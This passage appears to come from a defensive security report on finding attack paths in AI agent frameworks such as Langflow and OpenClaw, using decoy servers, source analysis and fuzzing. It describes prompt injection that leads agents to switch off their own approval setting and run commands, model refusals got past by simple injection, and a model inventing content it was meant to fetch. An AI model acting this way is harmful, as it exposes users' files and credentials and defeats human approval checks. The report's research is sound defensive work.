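A default setting may explain the disagreement. Until 1.13, Langflow logged every visitor in as a superuser unless the operator turned automatic login off. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* describes how anyone who could reach such a server could obtain an administrator's token valid for 365 days. The login requirement added in 1.3.0 does not keep attackers out of a server with this setting on. Two testers could therefore get different results on 1.4.2, finding the endpoint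 open with automatic login on and closed with it off.

The setting also makes other attack paths easier to use. CVE-2026-33017 normally requires the identifier of an existing public flow, but OSV notes that with automatic login on, an attacker can log in and create a public flow. Langflow's code described the setting as suitable only for development, yet it stayed on by default through 1.12.8. IBM has not said whether turning it off protects servers from the October flaws. The Metasploit module was tested on 1.8.4 with the setting on.

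### From disclosure to attack

The security company Sysdig measured how soon after the advisory attackers tried to exploit the public-flow flaw. It used decoy servers, which are deliberately vulnerable machines that record real attacks. Within hours of the advisory, it deployed Langflow decoys across several cloud providers and regions. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) puts the advisory at 20:05 UTC on 17 March and the first attempt at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours later. Sysdig knew of no public proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that triggers the flaw) at the time. It concluded that attackers had worked from the advisory, which named the endpoint and explained the mechanism.

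Six IP addresses attacked the decoys in the first 48 hours, but two people could have been behind all of them. Four of the addresses sent identical requests, and Sysdig thinks they probably belonged to one operator. The other two sent stolen data to the same server.

The interval was much longer for other Langflow flaws. Fifty-four days passed between Tenable's disclosure of the upload flaw and the first intrusion that VulnCheck has dated. CVE-2026-0768 had no fix and let attackers take full control of the server without logging in, but there were no reported attacks on it for almost eight months. Once attacks began, VulnCheck recorded more than 360 attempts on its British decoys by the following Monday, SecurityWeek reports. Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* reports that VulnCheck knew of no public proof of concept for this flaw either. VulnCheck did not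 add CVE-2024-37014 to its list of exploited flaws until August 2026.

Sysdig presents its twenty-hour figure as part of a wider trend, citing the Zero Day Clock project. The project found that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024, while organisations take about 20 days to deploy a patch. That median can only include flaws that someone exploited. A Langflow operator should plan for an attack within a day, but can't assume that a flaw nobody attacked in its first month is safe to leave unpatched.

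Lists of exploited flaws also lag behind the attacks. VulnCheck listed the upload flaw on 8 June, but an intruder had used it on one of VulnCheck's decoys on 20 May. CISA's catalogue, which sets deadlines for US federal agencies to fix flaws, added CVE-2025-34291 four months after VulnCheck did. By late August it held six of the twelve Langflow flaws on VulnCheck's list.

### Two intruders

Reiter and colleagues counted more than 15,000 successful attacks on VulnCheck's decoys, which ran real copies of Langflow. The attacks used three flaws: CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027. Only CVE-2025-3248 was in CISA's catalogue, so an operator who patched from that list alone would have missed the other two.

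One decoy, running version 1.6.9 with automatic login enabled, went online on 12 May. An intruder broke in through the upload flaw on 20 May, then installed a credential-stealing program, proxy software and a remote-access tool. On 29 May the intruder set up a scheduled job to keep access, and the next day ran the credential stealer for about twenty seconds. When VulnCheck's staff investigated on 8 June, the machine was connected to the intruder's control channel.

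Version 1.6.9 also contained the public-flow flaw, which lets an attacker run code directly and had been publicly known for two months. The intruder used the upload flaw instead, so fixing only the public-flow flaw would not have stopped this attack.

The intrusion on another decoy lasted longer, beginning on 22 April 2026 through CVE-2025-3248, more than a year after the fix. Proxy software followed on 19 May, a network tunnel on 25 May and cryptocurrency mining on 29 May. On 10 June the intruder switched off the system's audit log, leaving a gap in the record. On 23 June the intruder used CVE-2026-0769 to plant a hidden program on a machine they already controlled, then began scanning for other targets. VulnCheck attributes all of this to one attacker but does not explain how it connected the first entry with the activity four weeks later.

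Attackers' choice of path also depends on how the server is deployed. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that Sysdig watched one operator use two flaws against the same Langflow instance within a week in June. The operator put sustained effort into the public-flow flaw and sent only two requests using CVE-2026-55255, which lets a logged-in user run someone else's flow. Sysdig explains that on a server with one owner, CVE-2026-55255 adds nothing for an attacker who already has full code execution. On a shared service that isolates each customer's code, an attacker can use it to cross between customers by running a victim's flow with the victim's credentials. The operator also prompted the hijacked flows to reveal their API keys, a rare case in this record of an attacker using the language model itself.

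### Limits of decoy evidence

An intrusion on a decoy is strong evidence that an attack path is reachable in that version and configuration, because an outsider has followed it to the end without help. The logs also show the order of events and an upper limit on how long attackers took to start, since they may have attacked someone else's server earlier.

The logs do not show how many real servers were compromised. Every decoy is vulnerable by design, so some attempts will succeed, and VulnCheck does not say how many decoys or attackers produced its 15,000 attempts. A script that retried one machine every hour would account for over 2,000 attempts in three months. Counts of exposed servers do not show how many were compromised either. The Stack reported in June that Censys, which scans the internet, had found about 7,000 exposed Langflow instances. In August, VulnCheck could see hundreds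 that were still vulnerable. An exposed server may be patched or require a login, and a vulnerable one may never have been attacked.

Decoys also provide little evidence about typical configurations, because researchers choose how to configure them. Automatic login was the default, so the 1.6.9 decoy resembles a server that someone installed and left alone. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told The Stack that many such servers have public addresses because someone needed to show a flow to a colleague. That is plausible, but none of these sources measured what share of operators kept the default. The eight days before the intrusion are a single observation and include the time the intruder took to find the machine.

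A decoy records attacks only on the features it runs. It can record a successful exploit of CVE-2026-19286 only if its owner has enabled agent-to-agent calls and published an agent without authentication. But anyone who compared the public routes in Langflow's source code could have seen the missing check that caused the flaw.

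## Mapping paths by analysing source code

Analysts can find a missing check like Langflow's before any attacker does by reading the source code and tracing which inputs could reach which operations. This is static analysis, which doesn't run the program. It covers features not enabled on any decoy, and analysts can apply it to a new release the day it appears. However, testers still have to run the code to confirm its predictions.

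### Searching outward from the entry points

The analyst first lists the entry points and the sinks. A tool then parses the code and builds a graph whose nodes are functions, files or stored values. An arrow from one node to another means that the first calls the second or passes it data. The tool runs a breadth-first search from an entry point, visiting everything one arrow away, then everything two arrows away, and so on, and records each sink it reaches. Retracing the arrows from a sink back to the entry point gives a path. The search stays fast on large programs because it visits each node at most once.

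Podder, Koscinski and Ray (2026) ran such a search in *CAPE* on 30 open-source agentic applications. They first removed all test files, because test programs import almost everything and would make the whole code base look reachable. An ordinary vulnerability scanner had matched the applications' installed packages to 6,138 known flaws. For 43.3% of these flaws, the search found no route from any entry point to the affected package. One of the applications was OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. Its graph had more than 316,000 nodes and nearly 1.6 million arrows.

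Like GitLab's scan, this search covers only part of the reachability formula. It traces routes to the affected package, not to the flawed function inside it, and it can miss real routes because a program may choose which function to call only while running. Podder and colleagues therefore keep flaws with no known route but generally rank them lower. In OpenClaw, the installed copy of an XML parser contained the flawed lines and the search found no route to it, but the flaw still ranked 16th of 161.

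Taint analysis shows whether an attacker's data can reach the end of a call path, which a call graph alone does not show. The tool marks data from an entry point as tainted and follows it through assignments and function arguments. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, illustrates the difference with three agent tools that all run a system command. The first passes its argument straight to the command. The second overwrites the argument with a constant, so an attacker has no influence. The third passes the argument on only if it appears on an approved list. A search for command-running functions would report all three in the same way.

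### Where ordinary analysers lose the trail

In the repairs assistant, no line of code connects the attachment reader to the file-writing tool, because the model chooses the tool at run time. An ordinary analyser treats the model as a remote service that takes in text and returns text. Its graph has no arrow for the model's choice, so the path has a gap at the model.

The way developers register tools also hides paths. A decorator, a short label above a Python function, may be all that makes the function a tool, and the rest of the source may never call it. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of about 25 lines. A research agent has a decorated web-search function and can hand its job to a second agent, which sends email through a tool on a remote MCP server. The two agents share a memory. An ordinary call graph omits both the handover and the link to the email tool,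 and the remote tool's code isn't in the repository.

A quick remedy is to have the analyser treat the model's output as tainted whenever its input is. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACaM* with Pysa, a taint analyser for Python, on 14 agents in which they had planted leaks. Pysa's score fell from 0.342 out of 1 to 0.225 because the crude approximation added noise. Semgrep, which matches patterns in code, scored 0.265.

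A better approach is to model the framework itself and draw an arrow from the dispatch step to every tool the framework would let the model call. This overstates what happens in any single run but suits a tester who has to assume that an attacker can steer the model.

### One application, two framework versions

With those arrows in place, two versions can be compared by searching each one for paths and seeing which paths appear in only one. Suppose the housing association upgrades its framework again, from 2.4 to 2.5. One line of its application creates the agent and names two tools, the attachment reader and the work-order writer. The framework adds its page fetcher by default. The package also contains a cost calculator that doesn't stop formulas from reaching the programming language's dangerous functions. This calculator is off by default in version 2.4 but on by default in version 2.5.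 The new release also restricts the attachment reader to its folder.

| Arrow | In 2.4 | In 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's PDF → prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier's web page → prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt → model → dispatch | Yes | Yes |
| Dispatch → attachment reader | Yes | Yes |
| Attachment reader → any file on the server | Yes | No |
| Dispatch → page fetcher | Yes | Yes |
| Page fetcher → any address on the internal network | Yes | Yes |
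| Dispatch → calculator | No | Yes |
| Calculator → running code | Yes | Yes |

In version 2.4, a search from the PDF arrives at the prompt, the model and the dispatch step, then at the two tools, and finally at two sinks: reading any file and contacting any internal address. A search from the supplier's page ends at the same sinks. The calculator already has its arrow to running code, but the search never gets there because no arrow leads to the calculator. Each pair of entry point and sink has only one route in this small graph, so the pair is enough to identify the path:

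P(2.4) = {PDF → file, page → file, PDF → network, page → network}

P(2.5) = {PDF → code, page → code, PDF → network, page → network}

Subtracting one set from the other gives the changes:

- added: PDF → code and page → code;
- removed: PDF → file and page → file;
- unchanged: PDF → network and page → network.

Both versions have four paths, so a tester who compared only the totals would miss that an outsider who could previously read files can now run code.

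The flawed calculator was already on the association's server, so "present" was true in both versions, and the new default made "enabled" true as well. The association did not edit anything, so a scan of its own repository would give the same result before and after the upgrade. To detect the change, the analyser has to analyse the installed framework along with the application and work out the value of a setting that does not appear in the application's code.

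Source code analysis also needs the right version of every package. Podder and colleagues built each application locally because GitHub's generated dependency lists were unreliable. For one project, GitHub listed version 7.10.1 of a package, but the local build installed 7.0.0.

Upgrading a framework can also close an attack path. Santra and colleagues found an agent that let a user's question reach the Python interpreter in DSPy, a library for building language-model programs. In DSPy 2.5.x and earlier, the interpreter runs code inside the agent's own process, while later versions run it in a sandbox. The same application code is therefore far more dangerous on the older releases.

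### Drawing the missing arrows

Wang and colleagues' system, AgentFlow, relies on a registry of 143 framework constructs, such as tool decorators, handovers and session objects. The registry covers the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain with LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel. AgentFlow translates each construct into links that record which components belong to an agent, where control can pass and where data can flow. It reports a risk when text from a prompt can influence an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the agent's data can enter that tool's arguments.

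Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with two existing tools, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, on 60 projects. AgentFlow analysed 59 of them and recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 links per project. Agent-Wiz ran on all 60 but recovered a median of 4 nodes and 0 links. Agentic Radar failed on 29 projects and recovered a median of 2.5 nodes and 2 links. These counts don't measure whether the recovered nodes and links are correct.

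AgentFlow reported risks in 238 of 5,399 Python projects from GitHub. To check its accuracy, two of its developers read the code behind 100 reports and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the other 27, the path was real but they considered the sink harmless: 13 only read local files, 7 made read-only database queries, and 5 were restricted calculators. That standard is debatable, since an agent can do harm by reading a private file and quoting it in a reply. The developers also examined 100 agents that had sensitive tools but no reported risks, and found 9 missed risks, mostly involving custom wrappers or tools attached at run time.

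The registry is a weak point when the framework changes, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone must keep it up to date. If a new release renames a decorator and the registry is not updated, the decorated tool disappears from the graph, and the comparison will list its paths as removed. AgentFlow would probably also miss the calculator in the worked example unless someone had recorded the new default.

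ACaM, from Santra and colleagues, analyses each tool's code and ignores its description. The model chooses tools by their descriptions, but earlier studies of MCP tools found that the description didn't match the code in 10% to 13% of cases. Tools that look harmless alone can also be dangerous together. In one example, a news tool stores its access key in a shared variable, and a preferences tool leaks the key by sending everything in that variable to another service.

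ACaM records 19 standard properties of each tool, such as whether it reads secrets, runs generated code or writes to shared state. Static analysis determines most of them. A language model answers questions that the code's structure cannot settle, such as whether a condition is a permission check, but its answers cannot override established facts.

To test this, the researchers took ten real agents and made 14 variants, each with one or two hidden leaks. They scored every system on seven facts about each leak, including the tool that starts it, the secret, and the point where the secret leaves. ACaM averaged 0.980. Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone, with the best of three prompting strategies for each agent, averaged 0.903, and Opus 4.8 averaged 0.888. The models did almost as well as ACaM on six of the facts. On the seventh, the ordered chain of calls from the secret to the point where it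 leaves, they missed 40% and ACaM missed 7%. A tester needs this chain to see which step a release has changed. Newer models may do better at finding it.

Santra and colleagues then ran ACaM on 43 unmodified agents. It found 123 paths to code execution or exposed credentials, and the team confirmed by hand that each exists in the code. A separate AI agent checked about 1,800 less severe paths, so the evidence for those is weaker. In one agent, five entry points led to the same Python interpreter, so fixing one path would leave the other four. Language models working alone tended to stop at the first path they found.

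When ACaM was run repeatedly on the same code, 0.5% to 2% of the property values changed, so a small difference between releases may be noise. A run costs about $0.77 and takes about a minute per agent, which makes it practical to repeat the analysis on each version. ACaM also records calls that sanitize data but never treats the data as safe afterwards. If a release fixes a flaw by adding such a call, the path stays in the graph, and the tester has to rely on the later checking stage to detect the fix.

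### Checks along the path

Many fixes leave the sink in place and add a check in front of it, so a comparison of versions has to include the checks. For each sensitive operation, Cui's system, AgentSecGraph, records evidence of where the input may come from, whether it crosses a trust boundary, and whether anything in the code might block it. Across 67 repositories, it listed 23,866 sensitive operations in 51 minutes on a laptop. It traced a possible input source for 41.15% of them and found a possible check for 12.88%. It found a possible source for 84% of file writes but only 11% of calls to external tools.

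Cui reproduced 22 of the behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had protections or limits on use that ruled out a vulnerability in the conditions tested. Because Cui selected these cases, they can't be used to estimate how often a route is exploitable, but they suggest that a route from an agent's input to a powerful operation is often intended and guarded.

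On nine further cases, the full record kept 91.1% of the relevant security context, compared with 20% for a plain list of sinks and 40% for a simplified graph. Five of the cases had checks, and only the full record included them. The simpler versions omit checks by design, so the result measures how much information they lose, not how many vulnerabilities an analyst would find. That information matters in an upgrade, because if a release accidentally deletes an approved list, the sinks will look the same in both versions.

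The scanner's version also affects the results. On the same frozen copies of five repositories, an earlier version of Cui's scanner produced 531 candidates and a later one produced 508. A tester comparing two framework releases should therefore use the same scanner version for both.

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds known weaknesses as well as checks to the graph and searches it depth-first, following one route to its end before trying the next. It then runs the agent to see whether each route leads to a real violation. On five coding agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code), it produced 70 paths and 44 confirmed vulnerabilities, 12 of which have CVE numbers. On Langflow, it found 11 vulnerabilities, while AgentFuzz, which generates test inputs automatically, found 3 and the static scanner Agent Audit found none. On Aider, AgentLens found 8, AgentFuzz found none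 and Agent Audit found 3.

Nobody knows how many flaws those agents contain, so the researchers also tested AgentLens on 20 published flaws in one OpenClaw release. It found 15. Claude Opus 4.6 without the graph found none in one attempt and two in each of two others.

Where several paths share an entry point, a sink and the same weaknesses, AgentLens keeps only one before testing. This saves effort in a single audit, but if the next release closes the path that AgentLens kept, a comparison of the shortened lists may show it as removed while another path to the same sink is still open. A tester should compare the complete lists and shorten them only afterwards.

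### Tools declared in configuration

Some arrows come from configuration files rather than code. A developer can connect an agent to an MCP server by adding an entry that names the server, the folders it may use and the credentials it receives. In the repairs assistant, changing one such entry from the work-order folder to the whole disk would open a path to every file.

Agent Audit (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) parses nine configuration formats, including those of Claude Desktop, VS Code and Cursor. General code scanners such as Semgrep and Bandit do not interpret the contents of these files. Agent Audit's rules flag access to overly broad folders, servers from unverified sources, missing authentication and exposed credentials. Another rule flags changes from a saved baseline, which a team needs to know about when upgrading.

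Agent Audit's developers tested it on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, while Semgrep found 10 and Bandit 11, both with no false alarms. Agent Audit did better partly because it looked in more places, since ten of the flaws were in MCP configuration and twelve were exposed credentials. The developers built the benchmark themselves, and the tool did much worse on Langflow. Lv and colleagues report that it flagged dummy keys in test files as real credentials.

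Agent Audit follows data only within single functions, so it cannot trace a path that passes through several. It scans 22,000 lines in under a second, so a team could run it on every change. For a remote tool, it can check only the configuration entry and, if it connects to the server, the tool's description, not the underlying code.

### Old advisories, newer flaws

The systems described so far were tested on a single snapshot of each agent. The evaluation of ClawAudit comes closest to a test over time. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 602 advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. For 446 of them, they could recover the pre-fix versions of the files that the fix changed. They wrote their detection rules from the 229 of these published before 1 April. They collected the other 217 only after finishing the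 rules, then ran the test once.

The result was 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 queries for CodeQL, a tool that stores a program's structure as a database and runs queries on it. Many look for an operation that lacks its usual check. For example, one CodeQL query finds code that joins a filename to a folder path when the filename's variable name suggests outside input and nothing in the same function checks that the resulting path stays inside the folder. This query turns the workspace invariant for file tools into an automated search.

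| Rules | Earlier 229 advisories found | Later 217 advisories found |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro alone | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep Pro with ClawAudit | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL security queries alone | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 79.0% | 75.1% |

The gap between the two periods is under four points in every row, which is within chance variation for sets of this size. If the rules had matched only details specific to the old flaws, they would have done much worse on the new ones. OpenClaw's developers evidently kept making, or at least discovering, the same kinds of mistake. A team that has written rules from a framework's past advisories has good reason to run them again on the next release.

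However, the split is by publication date, not by when developers wrote the flawed code, so a flaw disclosed in April may have been in the same release as one disclosed in February. The test therefore supports using the rules on later disclosures, but is weaker evidence of how well they would work on a redesigned component or a new feature. Detection rates for some classes of flaw also changed far more than the totals. CodeQL with ClawAudit found 90% of the earlier command-injection flaws but only 60% of the later ones, because two of its queries were too narrow to match the new flaws. There were only ten later cases, and all the evidence comes from one project.

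The scoring is also generous. ClawAudit gets credit for an advisory if any rule fires anywhere in any file that the fix changed, so a broad rule can score by flagging an unrelated line. The benchmark also leaves out the repaired files, so it does not test whether the rules stop firing once the flaw is gone. An upgrade test needs rules that fire before the fix and stop after it, because a rule that fires on both versions would list a closed path as unchanged. The fixes are public, so this test would be easy to add.

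Rules of this kind do worst where the code looks correct. ClawAudit found only 38% of incomplete blocklists with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL, because no pattern in the code reveals a missing entry. Langflow had an incomplete blocklist of this kind, which left out three components that should have been forbidden. Comparing versions can help. If a release adds a component that can run code but doesn't change the list, the tester can check whether the component belongs on it.

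### What the triage costs

Zhang and colleagues also ran the rules on the whole OpenClaw repository as of 5 June 2026, about 16,400 files. Semgrep with ClawAudit produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL with ClawAudit produced 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 findings from each set, and only 3 in each (12%) matched the mistake that the rule described. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. At ten minutes per finding, reviewing the Semgrep list alone would take about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, mostly spent on false alarms. Even a correct finding meant only that the code matched the pattern, not that an outsider could reach it.

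The rules raise many false alarms because many of them guess from a variable's name whether an attacker controls it, and they may not recognise a check in another function. All six correct findings in the sample came from narrow rules. The rules that fired most often, such as a broad one for file writes, produced none. A team could begin with the narrow rules, but the 66.8% and 75.1% detection rates are for the full rule sets.

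Full taint analysis is hard to use in place of ClawAudit's simpler queries, which finished in seconds or minutes. When the researchers ran CodeQL's standard security queries on the same repository, 21 of the 104 failed to finish within four hours each, including those for command injection and request forgery.

After reviewing the full list of findings once, a team can save time at each upgrade by looking only at new ones, but it would then miss the calculator. A reviewer of version 2.4 would reasonably have dismissed that finding because the calculator was off by default, and version 2.5 would produce the same finding in the same file, already marked as reviewed. The team needs to record why it dismissed each finding and check at every upgrade that the reason still holds.

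## Mapping paths by probing a running agent

Many operators can't analyze their agent's source code because the agent is a closed product or runs on a vendor's servers. They can still send the agent messages and watch what it does. A probe tests the installed version with its real settings, tools and model, so it can answer some questions that a code scan leaves open. But it covers less of the program than a scan does, and its results vary from run to run.

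### Asking an agent for its tools

Agent Interrogator is an open-source program that maps an agent's tools by questioning the agent. Its developer, Michael Samson, described and tested it in SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025). The tester supplies a short function that passes a message to the agent and returns the reply. A second language model (GPT-4.1 in Samson's tests) then works through the replies in two stages:

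1. It asks what the agent can do in general and reduces the answers to a list of capabilities, such as searching the web or managing email.
2. For each capability, it asks which functions the agent can call. It records each function's name, parameters and return type, including which parameters are required and their default values.

The program works in cycles and adapts its questions to earlier answers. According to *Agent Interrogator*, the documentation for version 0.2.0, the program stops when a cycle adds nothing new or when it reaches the tester's limit. In the first stage, it might find that the repairs assistant writes work orders, and in the second, it might find the tool's name and a filename parameter. That parameter would be worth testing because an attacker's text could reach the disk through it.

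Samson's target was the Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent, a deliberately insecure banking assistant built on LangChain. He questioned three variants 20 times each, with a limit of five cycles:

| Variant | Best runs | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, two functions | Found both | 19 runs found both, one found neither |
| Extended with Gmail tools through an MCP server | Found every function | Nine functions appeared in every run, three others in 75%, 55% and 45% |
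| Control, no tools | Reported none | No run reported an invented tool |

The control matters because a language model could easily make up plausible tools. The Gmail result shows that the method can find tools that are not in the agent's written instructions.

Most runs produced incomplete lists. One Gmail function, which replies to emails and could let an attacker send data out of the system, appeared in only 45% of runs, so at most 9 of the 20 lists can have been complete. Samson attributes the gaps to the five-cycle limit. This is consistent with the results, because the missed functions usually came up late in the sessions that did find them. A higher limit would require more model calls.

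### Comparing two inventories

A tester who questions the agent before and after an upgrade gets two lists of functions to compare. Version 0.2.0 gives every function an identifier computed from its name, parameters and return type, so the tester can match functions between the lists. An identifier that appears only in the newer list belongs to a new function or to one whose parameters have changed. A function that gained a parameter would look like one removal and one addition until someone compared the names.

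In the housing association's upgrade from version 2.4 to 2.5, the calculator would appear only in the second inventory, whereas a scan of the association's own code would miss it. The page fetcher and the attachment reader would appear in both inventories, the latter with the same identifier even though the new version confines it to its folder. Comparing the inventories would therefore show that the model can now call the calculator, but not that the calculator can run code or that the path from a PDF to private files has closed.

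Missed tools also create false differences between versions. Suppose a tool exists in both versions and each run has a 45% chance of finding it. The chance that exactly one of two runs finds it is 2 × 0.45 × 0.55, or about 50%, so comparing one run per version would report a false change about half the time. Merging several runs per version reduces these errors.

### What the agent cannot report

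Questioning a model can reveal only the tools that the framework describes to it. It would not have revealed LangGraph's history filter, Langflow's code-validation endpoint or CrewAI's PDF parser, because none of them is a tool. Agent Interrogator also stops at the first agent, so if one of that agent's tools is itself an agent, the inventory omits the second agent's tools.

Some attack paths bypass the model. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM Research's 2025 tests of two proprietary products. One was a platform where users build agents and write custom tools. Its debug interface let a user run a custom tool with any arguments, without involving the model, and the tool's code ran on the platform's servers.

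Testers who run the agent on their own machine can get a more reliable list by reading the messages between the agent and the model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Takedown* with eight widely used coding agents, whose names they withheld. They routed the traffic through a proxy, a server that relays and records messages. They sent prompts designed to trigger each kind of tool and watched for changes in the workspace and settings. They then studied the agents' code, reverse-engineering it where the source was closed. At least two agents ran part of their logic on the vendor's servers, so the researchers could observe that part only from outside.

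They reported 15 security issues. In five agents they could run any command on the user's machine, and in four they could steal files from anywhere on it, all without the user's approval. Most of these attacks combined smaller weaknesses. One agent kept its approval setting in a workspace file that its own file tool could edit, so instructions on a web page could make the agent switch approval off and then run commands. Requiring approval for any change to that file would stop this attack. Vendors assigned CVE numbers to two of the issues and considered some of the others intended behaviour.

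Two of the agents would also run tools that the user had disabled. A tool inventory would probably omit such a tool, even though the framework would still execute a call to it. Lee and colleagues traced part of the problem to unclear responsibility for checking calls. The model interfaces of OpenAI, Google and xAI rejected calls to tools that were not on the list, but Anthropic's did not at the time. An agent that relied on the provider for this check could therefore be vulnerable with some models but not others.

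### Thirteen attacks in two frameworks

Probing a running agent tests whether an attacker can make it misuse a tool, which an inventory doesn't show. In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) built a university information system with seven agents and synthetic student records, once in AutoGen and once in CrewAI. They ran each version with five models, all since superseded, and tried 13 scenarios on each combination of framework and model. In seven scenarios, they asked the agents for internal details such as instructions and tool lists. The others included attempts to reach internal network addresses, misuse the code interpreter and inject SQL.

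| Model | Rejected in AutoGen (of 13) | Rejected in CrewAI (of 13) | Rejected overall (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Grok 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| All models | 34 of 65 (52.3%) | 20 of 65 (30.8%) | 54 of 130 (41.5%) |

The frameworks differ by 14 attacks, while the models differ by two at most, which is too little to rank them. Nguyen and Husain credit AutoGen's design, in which agents hand over control explicitly and pass on the whole conversation. In CrewAI, a central agent delegates tasks and may rephrase them, which could hide signs of an attack from the agent that carries them out. Nguyen and Husain did not test this explanation by changing one feature at a time.

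Of the 65 pairs of tests, 51 had the same outcome in both frameworks. In all of the other 14, the attack succeeded in CrewAI and failed in AutoGen. Chance would rarely produce such a one-sided result, so something probably differed between the two set-ups. But 10 of the 14 pairs came from Grok 2 and Nova Pro, and the other three models showed little difference between the frameworks.

The wording of the attacks is one possible cause. The appendix lists different prompts for the two frameworks in 11 of the 13 scenarios. In the first, the CrewAI prompt asks the agent about its coworkers, while the AutoGen prompt asks it to list certain tools. In the two scenarios with identical wording, 2 of the 10 pairs differed, both with Nova Pro. The proportion was similar in the scenarios with different wording (12 of 55), so wording may not be the main cause, but ten pairs are too few to be sure.

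The scoring adds further doubt. One of the 13 "attacks" is an ordinary request for a student's record, included to check access controls. In two scenarios, Grok 2 in CrewAI invented the content it was supposed to fetch, and both count as successful attacks in the results table. An agent that got stuck in a loop counted as having rejected the attack, so a framework that stalls more often would look safer. Nguyen and Husain also ran each combination only once.

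The framework also mattered in larger comparisons, but no framework was safest with every model. *AgentCanary* (2026) ran eight models on the same tasks in three frameworks. The frameworks' average security scores were nearly equal (51.8, 50.4 and 52.3), but individual models' scores differed by up to 15 points between frameworks. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), a single model's attack success rate varied more than fourfold between frameworks. An average over five models, like the 52.3% for AutoGen, can therefore be a poor guide to any one model's security in that framework.

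*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the framework and the language model more carefully in web-browsing agents. Its statistical model included terms for the framework, the language model and their interaction, and all three had significant effects. But switching frameworks changes the prompt, the tools and the runtime together, as *ShellBench* (2026) points out, so even this design does not identify which of them caused a difference in results.

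### Generating test inputs

Thirteen fixed scenarios test only a small part of an agent. Fuzzing can test more by running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for faults. Ordinary fuzzers randomly change structured data, which works badly on agents because the model needs a sensible request before it will choose the right tool. These fuzzers also favour inputs that run new branches of code, which *VeriGrey* (2026) argues is a poor guide for agents because their behaviour depends mostly on which tool the model picks.

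AgentFuzz, from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, combines source analysis with probing. It needs the agent's code and a way to record which functions run. It works as follows:

1. It finds the sinks in the source code and traces backwards to the functions that lead to each one.
2. A language model reads the names of those functions, guesses what the component is for, and writes a request in plain English that should make the agent use it.
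3. AgentFuzz sends the request and records which functions ran.
4. It scores each request and picks the best one to improve. It may reword the request so that the agent chooses the right tool, or change the data in it to satisfy a condition in the code.
5. When a request reaches the sink, it inserts a harmless test value and checks whether the value arrives intact.

The score in step 4 is

score = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1/x) − P

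where S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the target, and x is the number of steps left to the sink. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request or route, so that it doesn't get stuck on one idea. S can add up to five points, while a request one step from the sink gets only half a point for distance, so the language model's rating decides most choices.

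Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, with a limit of five minutes per sink. It examined 828 sinks and found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 agents. The researchers confirmed all 34 by hand, and 23 received CVE numbers. The run took 69 hours of computing, or about two hours per flaw, and model calls cost no more than $6.90 per agent. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that uses static analysis to find candidate flaws, found 10 of the same flaws and raised 332 false alarms.

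The researchers checked 83 of the sinks that AgentFuzz had passed as safe and found one real flaw. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws across all the sinks it passed, although one case is a weak basis for an estimate. In this case, the agent stores text from one message, and the text reaches the sink only during the next one. AgentFuzz tests one message at a time, so it would have trouble with any path that runs through an agent's memory.

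The models' refusals gave little protection. To confirm 14 of the 34 flaws, the researchers had to get around the model's instructions or safety training, and simple prompt injection was enough each time. Some developers had told the model to reject risky requests instead of checking the input in code. Isolating the code-execution tool did not always help either, because other components, such as the parser that reads the model's output, also contained sinks.

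Other systems use generated inputs for different purposes. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, which looks for requests that make an agent exhaust its resources. It found 36 new flaws in 16 of 20 agents. *AGENTVIGIL*, by Wang, Siu and colleagues, describes a system that needs no source code. It repeatedly refines hidden instructions until they work, and it reached success rates of 71% and 70% on two public benchmarks. Those rates mainly measure how easily an attacker can steer the model, so they give little information about flaws in the framework's code.

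### When an attack fails

A successful probe shows that a path is reachable in the tested version, configuration and deployment. A probe can fail because the framework blocked the action, or because the model refused, chose another tool or failed at the task. Only a block by the framework shows that a security check worked.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a condition in which none of 20 attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku, while 60% succeeded against GPT-4o-mini. But Haiku resisted only 11 of the attacks. In the other 9 trials it never called a tool, so the attack had no chance to work. Wu and colleagues account for this by pairing every attack with a harmless task that needs the same actions. They count a failed attack as a defence only if the agent can complete the harmless task.

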